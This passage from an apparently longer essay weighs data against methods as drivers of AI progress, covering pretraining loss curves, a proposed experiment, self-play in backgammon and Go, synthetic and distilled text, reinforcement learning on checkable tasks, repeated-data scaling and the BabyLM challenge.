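Two leading developers published evidence about their own models in late 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. OpenAI tested all the models on the same fixed sample of its own code, which they had not been trained on. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

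In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

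The curve of loss on OpenAI's code reflects the combined effect of compute, data and methods, so it can't show how much each contributed. The kind of data also matters, since more good code in the training set would lower the loss but more history books would hardly change it. A sudden fall could therefore come from better code in the training data, a better method, a much larger training run or all of these.

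*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. When the company solved the problem, two years of research and unused compute took effect within months. If this is right, the dates on the curve show when OpenAI released its improvements and are weak evidence of when anybody discovered them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the curve may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

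Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports pairs of figures from a reply by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. The capability index combines results from many tests.

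| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Studies of pretraining alone, such as Patel and Han's or Gundlach's, leave out these gains. The gains are also hard to divide between data and methods, because people disagree about whether programs that check a model's answers count as data.

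*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, though compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Compute figures support the claim about algorithms. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That threshold is at most twice the largest run on Our World in Data's chart from January 2025, and models had improved greatly since then.

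Kaplan's statement does not necessarily contradict Mertens's group, whose sample of models ends in March 2025 and whose top performer, GPT-4.5, was exceptionally large. It does not contradict Millidge either, because in forecasts of AI progress "algorithmic" commonly means everything except compute, including better data. In that sense, the statement is evidence that something other than larger training runs drove recent progress, and Millidge would agree. It favours methods over data only if "algorithmic" excludes datasets, expert-written examples and practice environments.

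### An experiment that could settle the split

A larger version of Patel and Han's grid could answer much of the question for pretraining. It would need at least three recipes (a well-tuned LSTM, a 2019 transformer and a 2025 transformer) and datasets from 2019, 2022 and 2025. Researchers would train all nine combinations at several levels of compute from 10¹⁹ to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would replace most of Gundlach's extrapolation with measurements. Each of the largest runs would train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which Allen-Zhu estimates would cost roughly $100,000. With three step sizes for each combination, the 27 largest runs would cost about $2.7 million. The LSTM runs would raise that total, because LSTMs process tokens one after another and leave much of a modern chip idle.

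The 2019 dataset would be too small at that level, since a model would have to go through it about 110 times. Researchers could train one model on the repeated 2019 data and another on a larger collection, made by applying the 2019 selection rules to more of the web. Comparing the two models would show how much more text contributes, and comparing the second with a model trained on the 2025 dataset would show how much better selection contributes. Researchers would also have to count the compute used to filter and rewrite text for the newer dataset.

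Researchers could score the models by their loss on several kinds of fixed text and by their answers to exam questions written after the newest dataset was complete, so that nobody could have chosen the data to suit the questions. If new data produced a larger gain than a new transformer recipe at every level of compute, whether each was paired with an old or new version of the other, Millidge would be right about pretraining since 2019. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM kept growing up to 5 × 10²² FLOP, the largest single gain of the longer period would come from a method, though one that needed large computers and a great deal of text to show its advantage. If joint gains still fell as far below the product of the separate gains as 15 is below 44, any single percentage for data would be misleading, and researchers would have to report the gain from new data separately for each recipe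 and level of compute.

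## Methods that generate data or need less of it

Every dataset in such an experiment would start from text that people wrote, but a program that learns a board game can make its own examples, because the rules are enough to produce new positions and decide who won. People knew the rules of backgammon and Go centuries before 1926, so a shortage of recorded games can't have stopped machines from learning these games.

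### Backgammon from random play

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. For every turn, the program does the following:

- It rolls the dice and lists the legal moves, of which there are about 20 on average.
- The network estimates each side's chance of winning from every position those moves lead to, and the program plays the best move for the side whose turn it is.
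- The program adjusts the weights to bring its previous estimate closer to the new one.
- After the last move, it uses the actual result instead of a new estimate.

In its simplest form, the adjustment is

change in weights = α × (new estimate − old estimate) × slope of the old estimate

where α is a small number and the slope is the rate at which the estimate changes with each weight. If the network gives White a 50% chance now and 60% a move later, the program raises the first estimate slightly. The full version also corrects earlier positions, by less the older they are. With a fading factor of 0.7, a position three moves back gets 0.7³, or about a third, of the correction.

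The weights started at random, so at first both sides played terribly, and a game could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit the opponent's exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the board position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts' games using hand-designed features. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network the same features, it became much stronger than Neurogammon. The first full version lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. A later version finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, after 40 games.

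The program's analysis also persuaded experts to abandon an opening play that nearly all of them had used for 30 years. A network trained only to imitate their games would have learned the old play.

Backgammon suits self-play unusually well. The dice force the program to explore varied positions and help ensure that even random games end. Pollack and Blair reproduced some of TD-Gammon's success by hill-climbing. They made random changes to the weights of a 4,000-parameter network and kept those that helped it win, without using backpropagation or Tesauro's learning rule. They concluded that the success owed more to the game and the self-play arrangement than to the learning method. If so, the missing input was mostly compute. At 55 moves a game and 20 positions a move, playing 200,000 games with this network takes about 9 × 10¹¹ multiply-and-add steps, or 19 years of work for Richardson's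 imagined hall of 64,000 people. Even with the finished weights, one person would need nearly six working weeks to choose a move.

Learning from play was possible by hand for a small enough game. In 1961 Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player from about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it could face. Coloured beads in each box stood for the possible moves, and Michie chose the player's move by drawing a bead at random. He added beads of the drawn colours when the matchboxes won and removed them when they lost. The matchboxes learned to play well over a couple of hundred games against him. Anyone could have built this in 1926, so the missing input was the idea or a reason to try it.

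### Go without human games

Go is much harder to learn this way, since it has no dice and the value of a stone depends heavily on the stones around it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, solved the problem by adding a search to the training loop. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has a network that produces a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and it then favours the moves it explored most. After the game, training reduces

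(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, p is the network's probability for each move and π is the probability from the search. Suppose the network gave a move 10%, but half of the explored continuations began with it. Training then pushes the 10% towards 50%. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

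This works because the search finds better moves than the network does alone. In the final version, the search added 2,130 points to the program's Elo rating. A player with a 200-point lead in Elo wins about 75% of games.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network played 29 million games in 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same method but also learned from human games.

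Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. The network trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. In another test, they trained four designs on the same self-play games. Residual connections added over 600 Elo points, and so did combining two networks into one. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97% of games, so the design mattered a great deal even with identical data.

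DeepMind (2017), which built the program, gave the main credit to "the algorithmic change". The method also needed a great deal of computation. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the three-day run took about 1.6 × 10¹² evaluations of the network. At roughly 8 billion steps per evaluation, that is about 10²² steps, as many as it took to train talkie on 260 billion tokens of old text.

### Text that models write for other models

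No set of rules can determine whether a paragraph is good, so language models can't learn to write in quite this way. But they can learn from each other through *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate the output of a teacher model. The teacher is usually larger, as with DistilBERT, but doesn't have to be.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained eight models on the same 200 million tokens of web text, each with different starting weights and the text in a different order. Averaging the eight models' predictions lowered the loss from 3.57 to 3.32. A new model, the same size as each of the eight, trained on the original text mixed with text the eight had generated. Its loss was 3.36, which preserved 83% of the gain. Even when a single model of the same size generated the text, the new model did clearly better than that model, without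 any new human text.

Mixing in the real text matters because rare words and facts disappear when each new model is trained only on the previous model's writing for several generations, a problem that researchers call *model collapse*. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words of English and a model writes 10,000 words, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear, and a new model trained only on that text could never learn it.

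A model can also rewrite human text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. Training on the originals and the rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, about as much as training on 1.48 times as much original text would have. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens and helped about as much as 96 million new human tokens, or one for every 39 rewritten tokens. The benefit seemed to level off at 32 versions. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how one led to the next worked better, matching the effect of 1.80 times as much original text.

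These figures leave out Llama's own training text, which was about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times the 200 million in the experiment. The team argues that the gains don't come only from Llama's extra knowledge. But models as small as the ones they trained can't reliably follow instructions to rewrite text, so nobody could have started this process with 200 million tokens alone.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that, in models with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, text generated from a limited human collection was more useful than the same amount of new human text. The generator kept shifting towards material that the model had not yet learned. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared ways of turning web pages into tutorials, lists of questions, tables and mathematics problems, and found that the choice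 of instruction given to the generator affected results most. Generators with more than 10 billion parameters were not always necessary.

### Tasks with checkable answers

A program can check some of a language model's answers, such as the solution to an equation or a piece of code that must pass tests. In reinforcement learning on such tasks, the model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Microsoft AI (2026) used this method for MAI-Thinking-1, which got 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Microsoft did not distil it from any other company's model, so a model can learn to reason well without copying a stronger one.

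Unlike a Go program, a language model can't start reinforcement learning from random output. Every game of Go has a winner, even between two random players, so a program can learn from its first game. Random text almost never solves an equation. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 64 attempts have a 0.006% chance of including a success. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the chance is 96%. Pretraining on human text raises the success rate far enough for reinforcement learning to work. This is one reason Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), considers the recent success of reinforcement learning partly an advance in data.

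People also have to build the tasks, such as the copies of websites that models practise on. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including these tasks. Millidge compares the work to building the expert systems of earlier decades, except that experts now supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules. He thinks the need for so much of this work suggests that current systems lack something essential to general learning.

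The approach fails where nobody can build a faithful simulation or check the answer. Tesauro gave financial trading as an example, because a program may have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from. Burgess had the same problem with parole, since no set of rules could have generated another 3,000 men and shown which of them would violate it.

### Whether generated data counts as data

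People who call synthetic data an advance in method point out that a method produces it. AlphaGo Zero's games came from its own algorithm, and anyone with the program, the rules and enough compute could make more. On this view, better generated text comes from a better generator. Others call it data because the gain comes from the training examples, while the network and the way its weights change can stay the same. Jack Morris takes this side in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* when he counts calculators and compilers as data sources. Millidge does too, though he accepts that reinforcement learning also needed breakthroughs in method.

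AlphaGo Zero's improvement from self-play can be classified as progress in either data or algorithms. Silver's team trained the same network design on human games and on self-play games, and the self-play version won. An experiment that crosses recipes with datasets, like Patel and Han's, would count the self-play games as a better dataset and attribute the improvement to data, although DeepMind calls the change algorithmic.

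The choice can also change whether data accounts for most of a gain. Suppose a new model is 100 times as efficient as an old one, with a factor of 4 from better selection of web pages, 5 from a better network and 5 from synthetic text. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 65% of the gain if synthetic text counts as data, and 30% if it counts as method. The present-day claim that data explains most of the current progress in AI would then be true only if synthetic text counts as data.

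It is more informative to list what people still have to supply.

| Way of getting data | What people supply | What the computer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The rules | Games and their results |
| Distillation | The text the teacher learned from | The teacher's output |
| Rewriting | Original documents, and the text the generator learned from | New versions of the documents |
| Checkable tasks | Tasks, a checking program and text for pretraining | Attempts and their scores |

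According to the waiting claim, finished methods went unused until somebody collected the data. Self-play is evidence against this, whichever label one prefers, because nobody had to collect any data. The other three rows fit the claim better because they all depend on large amounts of human text, but the text alone would not have been enough. Mathematics problems with a checking program are of little use for reinforcement learning until a model can solve some of them, which takes a great deal of compute and a suitable method.

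### More from the same text

Developers are under pressure to use text more efficiently because compute is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim's 2025 paper cites estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. After five years at those rates, developers would have about 1,000 times the compute and 16% more text.

The simplest response is to go through the text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. One with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

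D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. It gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

Getting the most out of a small collection of text takes a lot of compute. With 100 million tokens, the best results took about 7,000 times as much compute as training a model of the usual size for that much text in a single pass.

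The formula probably overestimates the value of heavy repetition, because it assumes that extra passes never do harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured that value directly by comparing training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as new text. But at a total of 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about 5.5 passes, compared with about 25 under Muennighoff's formula. With 500 million different tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes would reach the lowest loss. Within the range they studied, using more compute for a larger model or more passes would increase the loss.

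That limit applies to the one training recipe that Chai and Xiong used throughout. Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model could improve with better recipes, given 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. They used two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, which reduces overfitting, and the best setting was up to 30 times stronger than usual. Ensembling averages the predictions of several separately trained models.

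| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 |
| Stronger weight decay, one very large model | 3.43 |
| Average of many models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
| Average of many very large models | 3.17 |

Lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 is like narrowing a guess from 43 equally likely tokens to 24. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to achieve this. The last three losses are extrapolations to unlimited size, but five models of 1.4 billion parameters each were actually trained, and together they did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Training them took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as a balanced run would take on the same text at 20 tokens per parameter.

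Compute can replace some data, but this takes a lot of compute and a suitable method. Under the standard recipe, making the model larger eventually raised the loss. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found another improvement of this kind by also training the model to predict the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

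The BabyLM challenge is an open competition that tests such methods. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically use 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the standard tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words and ten passes over the text, but don't limit compute. In the round that *Findings* covers, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests emphasized grammar and general language skills, though, and a model trained on so little text would know far fewer facts.

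The model that won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in the 2025 BabyLM challenge learned by filling in hidden words, and its training program changed which words were hidden as the model improved. Other strong entries combined this exercise with next-word prediction. The 2026 challenge adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

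Children show that 100 million words can be enough to learn a language, though they also see, touch and talk to people, and evolution has prepared their brains for the task. Language models did not do well with so little text until the 2020s. The larger BabyLM track uses about as much text as a sponsor in 1926 could realistically have bought. But training a model of 100 million parameters on ten passes through that text requires about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have taken Richardson's hall almost nine million years.
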